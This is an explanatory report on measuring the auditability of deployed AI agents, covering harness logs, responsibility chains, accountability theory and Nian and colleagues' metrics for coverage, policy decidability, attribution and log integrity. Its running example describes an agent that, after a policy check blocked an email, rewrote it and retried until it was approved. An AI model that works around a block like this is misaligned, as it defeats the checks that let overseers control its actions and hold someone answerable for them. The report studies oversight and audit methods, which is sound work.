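# Measuring auditability and answerability in deployed AI agent systems

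## What do auditability and answerability mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are functions it can use to search a database, send an email or pay an invoice. When an agent does harm, somebody has to find out what it did and whether it broke a rule, and somebody has to answer for it. A system is *auditable* if its records let an outsider establish what it did, whether it kept to a stated policy and which parties were involved. *Answerability* for an action means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain it to a body entitled to ask, and may face consequences. Either can exist without the other, but writers on AI agents call both "accountability", which causes a fair amount of confusion.

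### How an agent acts, and what it leaves behind

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers run it inside a program called a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that calls the model, handles any tool calls in the output, and determines when the run ends. A tool call is structured output that names a function and supplies its values, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness reads the call, runs the function (or refuses to), and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then writes its next output. One run may repeat this loop many times.

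*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on, and from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel through which people access it. These boundaries matter to an investigator because a different company may run each part and keep its own logs. They also affect what "the agent did it" can mean. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, and the same is true of investigating one.

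A run leaves a record, or log, which is a series of stored entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative entry for one email. It holds the agent's name and version, the user account the agent acted for, the tool, the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment, the time, and an identifier that links the email to other systems' logs. It also cites a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. An entry with all of these fields is a good one, but many logs hold much less.

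The harness usually writes the log of its own conduct. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the log in every one. A log can also differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with the announcement that the flight is booked, but confirming that a reservation exists requires checking the airline's database.

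An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A chain of delegation often connects the principal to the final action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a typical chain as running from user to agent to skill to tool to service, possibly with a human approval along the way. A skill is a packaged capability, often from a third party, that an agent can pick up for a particular job. Suppose one agent hands a task to another, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside company's service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log may show the second agent's call to the service but not the first agent's involvement or how the skill came to be there. An auditor can then see which agent executed the action but cannot trace it back to a principal.

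### An email that disclosed too much

Nian and colleagues give the example of a firm's agent, working for a human operator, that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained information the firm should not have disclosed. An investigator wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

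If the log has only two entries, one for the database query and one for the email, most of the investigation remains to be done. Investigators would still need to find out which customer's data the query returned, whether the disclosed passage came from the firm's own records or from the outside service, and whether anyone approved the message.

Nian and colleagues add an earlier attempt to this case. The agent first tried to send a different email, and a policy check stopped it. The agent then changed the content and tried again, and a human approved. With only the two entries, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent found a way around a block. The difference affects the policy verdict, and it also means the human approver might have something to explain.

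Even a complete log of these events would leave out some things an investigator would like to know. An approval entry shows that someone using a certain account pressed a button. Zhao and colleagues caution that it does not show what the person understood or intended, and that a verdict on whether the agent followed a policy does not by itself determine legal responsibility.

### Accountability as a finding about the system

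Nian and colleagues define three levels. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. *Auditability* is the system's property of producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

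In the email case, auditing is the investigator's work after the complaint arrives. Auditability depends on what engineers decided much earlier about which fields the harness would store and who could change them. The investigator cannot make up for those choices later. If the harness never stored a field and its value left no trace elsewhere, no analysis can recover it.

The paper makes this precise by treating the run and the record as two different objects. A run is

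$$X = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{S}, \psi, \rho)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of components that took part, which can include agents, tools, skills, services and human principals. $\mathcal{S}$ is the sequence of steps. Each step has a type, an input, an output, a timestamp and some context, such as whether anyone had approved it. The function $\psi$ assigns every step to a phase of the run, and $\rho$ gives the responsibility chain for every step, from the immediate executor back to the originating principal. The record is

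$$\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{R}, \sigma)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a sequence of entries, each a partial observation of one or more steps, and $\sigma$ is whatever mechanism protects those entries from alteration (there may be none).

The auditor has $\mathcal{L}$ and wants to know about $X$. The system is auditable to the extent that the auditor can recover $X$ from $\mathcal{L}$ and trust the result. Nian and colleagues break auditability into five measurable dimensions.

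The framework's central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is nearly true by definition, because the framework takes accountability to mean that an auditor can reach a verdict from the record alone, and auditability to mean that the record is good enough for one. The claim therefore should not count for much as an argument. The framework is more useful for turning "good enough" into something people can measure and dispute.

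### Accountability as a relation between parties

The word "accountability" has a longer history and a less settled meaning outside computer science. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term.

Many writers on AI have borrowed their definition of accountability from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum need not be the party that delegated the work.

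Bovens divides account-giving into three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. In the email case, the actor might be the firm and the forum a privacy regulator. The firm would have to report how the disclosure happened. The regulator could ask why the agent had access to those records, reject a vague reply and ask again, and then reach a decision.

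Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. He uses the broader word "consequences" to cover bad publicity and to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress. Transparency alone is not accountability, since information can be published without any particular forum scrutinizing it. By that standard, a firm could put its agent's complete logs on a public website and still not be accountable to anybody.

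The two definitions call for different answers about the same email. Nian and colleagues ask which component, or which chain of components, was responsible. A complete answer would be "a third-party skill, invoked by the second agent, on a task that began with this user." Their chains do reach back to human principals, but being in the chain does not oblige a person to explain anything, and the framework includes no forum that could demand an explanation. Bovens asks who must answer, and to whom. A skill cannot be questioned, but a regulator can summon the firm before anyone has worked out which component failed, and can fault the firm for not knowing.

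So the slogan about auditability does not hold for Bovens's sense of the word. A board can dismiss a manager whose department kept no records, and the missing records may be the reason. Poor records do make the questioning worse, because the forum has little with which to test the actor's account.

Cranefield and Oren distinguish causal responsibility, where someone's behaviour can be linked to a failure, from task-based responsibility, where someone had the job of seeing to the matter. They cite the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's example of a bus passenger who did not take an empty seat, so two strangers sat together, met and later married. The passenger is in some sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call him to account for it. With the email, the skill may have caused the disclosure, an employee may have had the task of vetting skills, and the firm may have to answer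 to the regulator. A log can help a great deal to establish causal responsibility, but who had which task and who owes an explanation to whom depend on contracts, job descriptions and law.

Drawing on the work of Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, Cranefield and Oren trace auditability to the estate steward, who had to keep accurate books for an auditor to check against clear standards. They trace answerability to the Athenian official, who had to appear before a public assembly ten times a year to justify his conduct.

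From here on, "answerability" means the second of these relations, where the actor is an identifiable person or organisation. This definition is stricter than some others. Bovens links the word mainly to the stage of questioning, and other authors apply it to the duty to reply, with or without consequences. Nian and colleagues call an agent's *actions* answerable if an auditor can reconstruct and attribute them. This report uses "accountability" only where a source does, and with that source's meaning.

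In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply Bovens's definition to AI. They think software cannot be the actor, since nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse, and they go on to study arrangements in which no suitable actor exists. Cranefield and Oren are more open to the idea. In their imagined earthquake-relief operation, a human operator questions delivery robots about a delay, gets explanations and changes the rules they follow. This is a real exchange of accounts, and it leads to better conduct. But when several drones later fail because the operator had postponed their maintenance, the supervisor examines the operator's decision. Software can evidently supply part of an explanation, but it is much more doubtful that it can bear consequences in any sense that matters to a forum.

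### Observability, monitoring and alignment

Software teams already collect a lot of data about their agents, but this data may not be enough to audit them. *Observability* is the practice of tracing a running system so that its developers can debug it and keep it fast. A trace is usually made up of spans, which are timed records of single operations. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such traces, has draft conventions for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for an agent's name, version and conversation identifier.

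Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a trace must include the operation name and the model provider, and should normally include details such as token counts. Recording the messages to and from the model, including the arguments of its tool calls, is opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. That default is sensible for debugging, but it could leave the person investigating the email with a trace that shows when the agent called the model and how much text came back, but not the text itself.

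Nian and colleagues argue that tracing is not enough for an audit even when it captures more than this. A dashboard can record every prompt and tool name but still omit approvals, the category of data involved and the caller's identity, and lack any protection against later edits. Observability lets an operator see that something happened, but an auditor must be able to determine from the record what happened, whether it complied and who was responsible.

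A team could partly fix the missing content by switching on more fields, but this would not settle whether an outside auditor can trust the trace. A developer debugging their own system has no reason to doubt it, while an auditor may have to consider that the party under investigation wrote the trace and could have changed it.

*Monitoring* means watching a system while it runs, so that a person or a program can step in. It can stop a harmful email before it is sent, which an audit cannot do. But monitoring doesn't remove the need to explain blocked actions, as Nian and colleagues say, or to keep a trace of allowed ones. A monitor can also produce good audit evidence if its designers have it store each decision and the reasons for it.

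*Alignment*, the effort to make models behave as people intend, lowers the chance that an agent will misuse customer records. But many failures of deployed agents have other causes, such as a tool that behaves unexpectedly, a change in an outside service, an updated skill, or a careless approval. Nian and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model remains unauditable inside a poorly instrumented system. That seems right, because if the harness never stored the body of the email, an investigator will find it as hard to show that the agent followed the policy as to show that it broke it.

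## How can auditability be turned into numbers?

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the end of an audit. An investigator who has finished the job should be able to write down a verdict with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

The action under audit is $s$, and its context is $c$. The compliance verdict $\nu$ is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. The responsible component, or chain of components, is $r$, and the record's protection against alteration is $\sigma$, as before. A full verdict on the firm's email might be that the agent sent it ($s$) on a second attempt, after a policy check blocked the first and a human approved the new text ($c$); that the email broke the rule on customer data ($\nu$); that the chain runs from the email tool through the agent to a named operator ($r$); and that nothing protects the log from editing ($\sigma$).

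Each part of the verdict requires its own kind of evidence, so the framework has five dimensions. In the same order, they are *action recoverability*, *lifecycle coverage*, *policy checkability*, *responsibility attribution* and *evidence integrity*. Each dimension has two metrics, roughly one for whether the evidence exists and one for how good it is.

### A run with half its log missing

To illustrate the formulas, the table below breaks the email run into six policy-relevant steps and pairs them with an invented log that records three of them. Policy-relevant steps include tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents, but not the model's internal states. In this example, an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct a step (the tool, its arguments, the result and the time), and every step has a true responsibility chain of three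 links, from the tool through the agent to the human operator.

| Step | Phase | In the log? | Fields kept | Chain links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query the customer database | Gathering data | Yes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 2. Call an outside service | Gathering data | Yes | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 3. Try to send an email (blocked) | Blocked attempt | No | none | 0 of 3 |
| 4. Rewrite the email and retry | Retry | No | none | 0 of 3 |
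| 5. Human approves | Approval | No | none | 0 of 3 |
| 6. Send the email | Delivery | Yes | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

The entry for the database query contains only the tool and the time, so it omits the agent's request and the result. The entry for the final email lacks only the result, which is the mail server's reply. For both steps, the log identifies the tool and the agent but not the operator.

### Actions and phases

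The formulas use the model of a run $X$ and its record $\mathcal{L}$ from the previous section. Several log entries may describe the same step, so Nian and colleagues first pool what the entries contain. If $\phi(j)$ is the set of steps that entry $r_j$ describes, the recoverable fields for step $s_i$ are

$$\widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L}) = \bigcup_{j:\, s_i \in \phi(j)} \mathrm{fields}(r_j)$$

Two thin entries can therefore add up to one good description. The *action coverage rate* is the share of policy-relevant steps about which the log contains anything at all. If a run has $N$ policy-relevant steps, and $C$ is the set of those with at least one recoverable field, then

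$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|C|}{N}$$

In the example this is 3/6, or 0.5. *Record fidelity* looks only at the covered steps and averages the share of necessary fields that survive for each. The necessary fields are the smallest set from which an auditor could reconstruct the step's outward effect. If step $s_i$ needs $n_i$ fields and $k_i$ of them are recoverable, then

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{s_i \in C} \frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

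Fidelity in this example is (2/4 + 4/4 + 3/4)/3 = 0.75. Coverage and fidelity detect different faults. For example, a log that records every tool call but none of the arguments or results has perfect coverage and very low fidelity. By convention, a run with no policy-relevant steps scores 1 on both metrics, and a run that has relevant steps but logs none of them has a fidelity of 0.

Fidelity can fall when a firm logs more, which is a problem if the metric has a pass mark. Suppose the human approval now leaves a log entry, but one that records only the time. Coverage rises to 4/6, but fidelity falls to 0.625 because the new entry lowers the average. If the pass mark for fidelity were 0.7, the firm would go from passing to failing by recording more. Multiplying the two metrics would avoid this, since the product is the average share of necessary fields recorded across all six steps, which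 rises from 0.375 to about 0.42. Nian and colleagues do not combine them this way.

Lifecycle coverage deals with phases. The formulas divide the run into segments $I_1, \ldots, I_q$, each an unbroken stretch of steps with the same phase label. The log covers a segment if an auditor can infer from it both that the segment occurred and what kind of phase it was. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of segments covered, and *gap burden* is the total size of the rest:

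$$\mathrm{LPC} = \frac{|\{I_\ell : I_\ell \text{ is observed}\}|}{q}, \qquad \mathrm{GB} = \sum_{I_\ell \text{ not observed}} |I_\ell|$$

The example has five segments and the log shows two (gathering data and delivery), so phase coverage is 0.4. The gap burden is three steps. Nian and colleagues want both numbers because a run with 90 percent phase coverage might be missing one short phase or one that lasted a thousand steps.

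A segment's size can be measured in steps or in time, and a deployment's operators have to pick one. The choice can greatly change how much of a run counts as unlogged. If the approver took two hours to press the button and the agent did everything else in a minute, the unlogged approval is one of six steps but nearly all of the run's duration.

### Rules, responsibility and integrity

Nian and colleagues restrict policy checking to *structural policies*, rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Given such a rule $\pi_j$ and a log, there are three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable (written $\bot$), when the log lacks something the rule depends on. For a set of rules $\Pi$, the *structural policy decidability rate* is

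$$\mathrm{SPDR} = \frac{|\{\pi_j \in \Pi : \pi_j(\mathcal{L}) \neq \bot\}|}{|\Pi|}$$

Suppose the firm has four rules for this run. The outside call must go to an approved service, which can be checked because the log holds the call's arguments. The email must go out in office hours, which can be checked because the log has the time. The database query must read only the record of the customer concerned, which can't be checked because the query's arguments are missing. A human must approve the email before the agent sends it, which can't be checked either, because the log has no approval entry and is too incomplete for that to show that nobody approved. Two of the four rules are decidable, so the rate is 0.5.

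The rate would be the same if the email had gone out at midnight, because a proven violation counts as much as proven compliance, which is right for a measure of evidence. But the rate also depends on who writes the list of rules. If the firm dropped the two rules that lower its rate, the rate would double, and a firm with no rules gets a rate of 1 by convention.

The companion metric, *audit detection latency*, applies to a rule that the log shows to have been broken:

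$$\mathrm{ADL}(\pi_j,\mathcal{L}) = t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{violate}}$$

Here $t_{\text{violate}}$ is the time of the earliest violating action, and $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the earliest time at which someone could have detected the violation from the log, whether or not anyone looked. If the harness wrote its entry immediately, the midnight email has a latency of seconds, even though the firm learned of it only when the recipient complained a day later.

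For responsibility, let $d_i$ be the length of the true chain behind the $i$-th policy-relevant step, and let $\hat{d}_i$ be the length of the longest unbroken part, counted from the executor, that an auditor can recover. *Attribution completeness* is the share of steps with a fully recovered chain, and *attribution chain depth* is the average length recovered:

$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{d}_i = d_i\}|}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{ACD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{d}_i$$

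Only the outside call has a complete chain, so completeness is 1/6. Average depth is (2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6, or about 1.17. Depth is hard to compare between systems, because 1.17 links is a poor result when the true chains have three links and impossible when they have one. Depth also excludes any name that comes after a gap in the chain. If a log names the tool and the operator but not the agent between them, the recovered length is one, even though many investigators need the operator's name most.

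All of this assumes a single chain. When several agents jointly produce an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that shows which components' outputs influenced which other components' actions. Completeness then means recovering the relevant part of that graph. They do not give a formula for this case.

*Integrity strength*, for the last dimension, is a ranking with four levels:

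- Level 0: nothing would reveal a change to an entry.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2: each entry is linked to the one before by a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash), so changing one entry breaks the links that follow.
- Level 3: the system also signs entries or batches digitally, and a third party can verify them without relying on the system that wrote them.

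If the firm keeps its log in an ordinary database table that staff can edit, the log is at level 0. The companion metric, *verification cost*, is the time needed to check the protection over the whole log. These levels concern only changes made after an entry was written, so a signed entry may still have been false from the start.

### The pass mark

Seven of the ten metrics enter the formal definition of auditability. Given a set of rules $\Pi$ and a list of thresholds $\theta$, a run $X$ with record $\mathcal{L}$ is *auditable* if

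$$\mathrm{ACR} \geq \tau_{\mathrm{ACR}},\quad \mathrm{RF} \geq \tau_{\mathrm{RF}},\quad \mathrm{LPC} \geq \tau_{\mathrm{LPC}},\quad \mathrm{GB} \leq \tau_{\mathrm{GB}},$$

$$\mathrm{SPDR} \geq \tau_{\mathrm{SPDR}},\quad \mathrm{AC} \geq \tau_{\mathrm{AC}},\quad \mathrm{IS} \geq \tau_{\mathrm{IS}}$$

Nian and colleagues exclude detection latency, chain depth and verification cost. They regard these measures as diagnostic because the measures describe how slow or burdensome an audit will be, but not whether one is possible.

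A run has to pass every test separately, so high coverage cannot make up for a log that anyone can edit. But the result depends heavily on the thresholds, which each deployment sets for itself. If the firm requires coverage of 0.5, fidelity of 0.7, phase coverage of 0.4, a gap of at most three steps, decidability of 0.5, attribution completeness of 0.1 and integrity level 0, the example run counts as auditable, even though nobody can tell from its log whether a human approved the email.

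Nian and colleagues partly guard against this by adding two requirements for accountability, as they define it, to be achievable. Besides the thresholds being met, an auditor must be able to reach a verdict on *each* relevant policy from the log alone and recover the responsibility chain for each violation. The example run fails that test. But if every relevant policy must be decidable, it's hard to see what a decidability threshold below 1 is for, unless it's a rough indicator of how likely the next investigation is to succeed.

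The definition also covers one run at a time. A buyer or regulator would want to know how auditable a system is over thousands of runs, and the framework has no rule for combining their results. An average would hide the bad runs, which are presumably the ones somebody will want to investigate.

Four of the five dimensions depend on the fifth, evidence integrity, since high scores mean little if someone has quietly edited the log. Policy checking also depends on both action recoverability and lifecycle coverage, because an auditor cannot check a rule about approvals if the approvals were never logged. Responsibility attribution is parallel to policy checking and is a separate requirement for the verdict. The list of inequalities doesn't reflect this structure. It includes integrity as an ordinary condition, which a firm can disable by setting the threshold to level 0.

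### Why five dimensions?

Nian and colleagues argue for five dimensions because each part of the verdict needs one, and without it the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. They add that each dimension can fail while the others hold. A log may record many events but lack the approval fields that a rule depends on. It may record single actions well but omit retries. It may support policy checks but not connect a third-party skill to whoever called it. Even a log that appears to have none of these faults may be open to editing. None of these examples shows action recoverability failing on its own, and given the dependencies between dimensions, it is hard to see how it could.

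They then consider candidates for a sixth dimension. They say that detection latency already covers timeliness and that record fidelity largely covers interpretability. Privacy limits how a firm may collect evidence but is not part of auditability itself.

The treatment of privacy seems fair, but the treatments of detection latency and record fidelity are less convincing. The definition leaves out three metrics, including detection latency, so a system whose logs became available two years late could still pass. Record fidelity measures only whether fields are present, not whether anyone can understand them.

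The argument also can't be stronger than the verdict it starts from. Nian and colleagues chose the five parts, and someone who expected something else from an audit would arrive at a different list. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), for example, divides the subject into quantifiability, traceability and "interventionability", arguing that traceability without a way to intervene only allows reconstruction after the fact. Nian and colleagues treat intervention as one way of producing evidence, so they leave it out of the verdict. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness and that robots, or agents under real-time safety constraints, may need further dimensions.

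Zhao and colleagues have already changed the framework in their continuation of it. They separate showing that nobody altered the entries (integrity) from showing that none are missing (completeness). They also move policy checking from single actions to whole claims about an agent, and a claim stays undecidable until all the evidence it requires is available.

### Counting what is not there

The most serious problem with the metrics is their denominators. Coverage in the example is 3/6 because we know from the story that there were six steps. An auditor who has only the log sees three entries, and would put coverage at 3/3, phase coverage at 2/2 and the gap at zero. Average chain depth would rise from 1.17 to 2.33. The scores would improve further if the log also lost the database query and the final email, because the single remaining entry, for the outside call, would score perfectly on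 every one of these measures.

Some of the metrics can be computed without knowing what actually happened in the run. Fidelity needs only the entries and a list of necessary fields, decidability needs the entries and a list of rules, and integrity strength and verification cost depend on how the log is stored. But action coverage, phase coverage, gap burden and both attribution metrics do require that knowledge. Nian and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their phase coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help. A marker would help if the harness recorded the start of an approval and then lost the rest, but not if it never logged the phase at all.

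Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found the same problem. They describe trace completeness, the share of a run's events and relations that appear in its trace, which is close to action coverage. They class this measure as proposed rather than established because they found no agreed definition and no accepted way to obtain the true run for comparison. They think the practical approach is to run agents in a specially instrumented harness that records everything, then score the ordinary log against that record.

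This would make coverage a property that a laboratory can test before deployment, rather than one that an investigator can read off a log after an incident. Such a test is still useful, but its result may not carry over to live conditions. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines the component that decides whether each tool call may go ahead, which itself relies on a database, a cache, a policy engine and a network. If the component allows a call and its record of the decision is then lost, the action goes ahead and leaves no evidence. If it records a decision that it never managed to deliver, the log lists an action that may not have happened. Both failures are most likely when the system is under stress, so a test in calm conditions probably overstates coverage under stress.

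Attribution is also hard to score because people who have watched the whole run may still disagree about its true structure, such as whether the agent rewrote the email because of the block or had already planned a second draft. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that one run often has several defensible graphs of what depended on what, so a score against a single "correct" graph partly measures whether annotators agree. They suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, scoring each link separately and giving less weight to contested ones, or using the smallest graph that explains the outputs when someone replays the run. With any of these methods, they would also report how much the annotators agreed, because a system's score above that level means little.

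They propose two other measures that are easier to obtain. Dependency coverage is the share of true dependencies between steps that the trace captures. An experimenter can estimate it by altering one step, replaying the run and seeing whether a later step changes, which takes one replay for each suspected link. Temporal consistency can be checked using the log alone, although a consistent log can still omit half the run. One violation would be an approval dated after the email it supposedly allowed.

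### What other schemes count

Another way around the denominator problem is to fix in advance a list of what a good record of any decision should contain. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, uses seven properties: the inputs, the policy basis, the operator's identity, the authorization, the model's reasoning, the action taken, and the state of the world afterwards. A program rates each property as fully available, partly available, absent, or opaque (it exists but outsiders cannot inspect it).

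Solozobov applied this to traces in six vendor formats. The formats from Amazon's Bedrock and OpenAI's agent toolkit scored highest, at 85.7 percent, or six of seven properties. LangSmith's and Anthropic's formats scored 71.4 percent. Scores were lowest, at 42.9 percent, for the OpenTelemetry format as used by Google's Vertex platform and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Every format captured the action itself, but none gave access to the reasoning behind it.

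These figures are only weak evidence about the vendors. Solozobov used one trace per format, each a hand-made example that came with the rating software, and was the only person to assess the results. A different example could have changed any of the scores. Two traces can also get the same score while missing different information. The OpenTelemetry and Model Context Protocol examples both scored 42.9 percent, but the OpenTelemetry example identified the operator and had nothing on what the agent was authorized to do, while the Model Context Protocol example covered authorization but didn't identify the operator. An investigator trying to find out who was behind an action would get an answer only from the OpenTelemetry trace, and the percentages don't show that difference.

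Solozobov's later paper, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), deals with this by making the weakest property the headline. It has eight properties, each with a declared list of required evidence $R_p$, and the score for a property is the share of its list that the trace contains and ties to the decision in question:

$$r_p = \frac{|\mathrm{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}, \qquad R_{min} = \min_{p \in R} r_p$$

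Here $R$ is the set of properties that a particular claim depends on. For example, the claim that the agent had permission to send the final email depends on two properties, permission and the action itself. Permission has four required items: the requested action, the decision to allow it, the rule behind the decision, and the principal on whose authority it rested. The example log has only the requested action, so permission scores 0.25. The action also has four required items (the tool, its arguments, the result and the resulting change), and the log has two of them, so it scores 0.5. The claim gets the lower score, 0.25. An average would have given 0.375, and adding more well-documented properties would have raised it further without providing any more evidence about whether the agent had permission.

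For checking a single claim, the minimum seems the better choice, but it has had little testing. The software released with the paper checks twelve fields and reports something close to an average rather than the minimum, which ranges from 0.458 to 0.833 across four existing traces. The fixed lists only partly avoid the denominator problem, because they work for a decision that somebody already knows about. The blocked first attempt left no entry, so nobody would think to score it.

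*Assessing the Auditability of AI-integrating Systems* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2024) provides a checklist instead of a score. An auditor collects the provider's claims about whether the system is valid, useful and ethical, and identifies the evidence each claim needs. The evidence can concern the system, the model or the data, and can be documentation, raw sources such as program code, or logs. The auditor then checks whether there is a practical way to access it.

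They tried this on a tool in Moodle, a widely used learning platform, that predicts which students will drop out. They identified seven claims about the tool and judged the available evidence insufficient for four, including the claim that it reduces dropout. Another of the four was that the tool works equally well whatever a student's financial situation. More logging would not settle that claim, because Moodle does not collect data on students' finances. They did have enough evidence to reject the claim that the tool marks its predictions as AI-generated. As with the decidability rate, a claim that an auditor can refute counts in favour of auditability.

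The scheme was designed for systems that make predictions, and it does not cover delegation chains or blocked actions. But it does cover two things that the ten metrics miss: access to evidence, and evidence from outside the log. Nian and colleagues' verbal definition of auditability includes exposing evidence to an auditor, yet none of their metrics would fall if the firm refused to hand over its logs. They also require the verdict to come from the log alone, which excludes evidence such as the harness's source code. If that code shows that the harness cannot send an external email without an approval, an auditor has some reason to think that a human approved this one, even if the log does not record the approval.

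Researchers can also rate logging tools rather than runs. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare logging methods on ten yes-or-no criteria. Three concern where a method records (whole runs, single calls, or messages between components), five concern what it records, and two concern how it captures the data. Permissions have a separate criterion from identity, because an auditor may know which agent acted without knowing whether it was allowed to. None of the ten covers protection against tampering. The comparison helps developers choose a tool, but a method that can record permissions may not have recorded them in the run under investigation. Wang, Sun and colleagues also warn that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence.

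*DEMM-Bench* (2026) turns that warning into a test of scoring methods. It gives a method a case, a governance question and a set of retained evidence, then checks whether the method recognises which properties the evidence fails to establish. It tests for an error the paper calls the "container fallacy", in which a method treats the existence of a trace or ledger as proof that it contains enough evidence.

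### How high is high enough?

Nian and colleagues don't recommend values for their thresholds. They say the values will depend on a deployment's risks, regulation and rules, and suggest that expert judgement, legal requirements or experiments might supply them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) does set a threshold, for automated risk decisions whose correctness becomes known only months later. It combines the completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness of the evidence into a weighted score, which must reach 0.8. A multiplier lowers the whole score if completeness or reliability falls below its own minimum, so that fresh data cannot compensate for missing data. But the 0.8 was calibrated for that deployment, and there is no reason to expect it to suit an agent that sends emails.

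Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that policymakers and standards bodies draw up "audit profiles" for each sector, with minimum evidence requirements. This looks more promising than a universal percentage. A hospital regulator could probably say which fields an investigation into a wrong prescription would need, but would find it much harder to explain why record fidelity should be 0.85 rather than 0.8. A profile would also take the choice of rules and required fields away from the audited firm, which has an interest in keeping both lists short.

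Calibrating any threshold would require evidence that runs above it lead to sound audits more often than runs below it, and that evidence does not exist yet. Nian and colleagues have not measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system or carried an audit through to a verdict. They say that doing so would require a deployment with known violations, a full pipeline for collecting evidence, and an evaluator. In their experiments, they place one tool at integrity level 3 and report no values for coverage, fidelity or decidability.

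For now, they offer developers a form to fill in, the *Auditability Card*. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing or separated from the system that produced them. They completed a sample card for Aegis, a program some of them wrote that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. They disclose on the card that Aegis records allowed, blocked and pending calls as distinct states, captures only part of the delegation chain, and has no built-in way to recover if the logs are lost.

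## When can a log decide whether a rule was followed?

In the example run, the rule that a human must approve the email was undecidable because the log had no entry for the approval. Nian and colleagues distinguish "undecidable", which means that even the full log can't show whether the firm kept its rule, from "unknown", which means that an auditor partway through the log may still find out by reading on.

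### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about how this happens. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a structural policy $\pi$ requires, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose log entries could help to decide it. For an approval rule, these include the approval steps as well as the emails. As before, $\widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$ is everything the log contains about step $s_i$. Then

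$$\exists f \in F_\pi:\ f \notin \widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L}) \ \text{ for every } s_i \in S_\pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

By definition, a policy is decidable only if the entries about the relevant steps together contain every field the policy requires. If the log's format has no place for one of those fields, no entry can contain it, so adding more entries cannot make the policy decidable. A firm whose log has no field for approvals cannot check its approval rule, or any other rule that needs that field, even after ten million emails.

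Whoever designs a log's format decides which rules can be checked later, often before those rules exist. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that an organisation writes after its agent has run. A language model condensed each stored run into a short factual summary without seeing any rules, then checked each rule against the summary alone. One summary merged ten purchases into a single line and left out the amounts, which are needed to check a spending limit. In runs where customers could also operate tools, the summaries often omitted who had taken an action, and this caused most of the false alarms on a rule about phone roaming. The model had to say whether the agent had broken the rule and could not answer "undecidable", so a missing detail could produce a wrong verdict.

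The proposition is a little too strong, though. If approval counts as a required field, the proposition makes the following two rules undecidable from a log that shows recipients and sending times but not approvals, yet the log can decide some cases. The first rule requires every email to stay inside the firm or have a human's approval. An email to a colleague satisfies it whether or not anyone approved the email. The second rule requires both approval and sending during office hours. An email sent at midnight breaks it even if someone approved the email.

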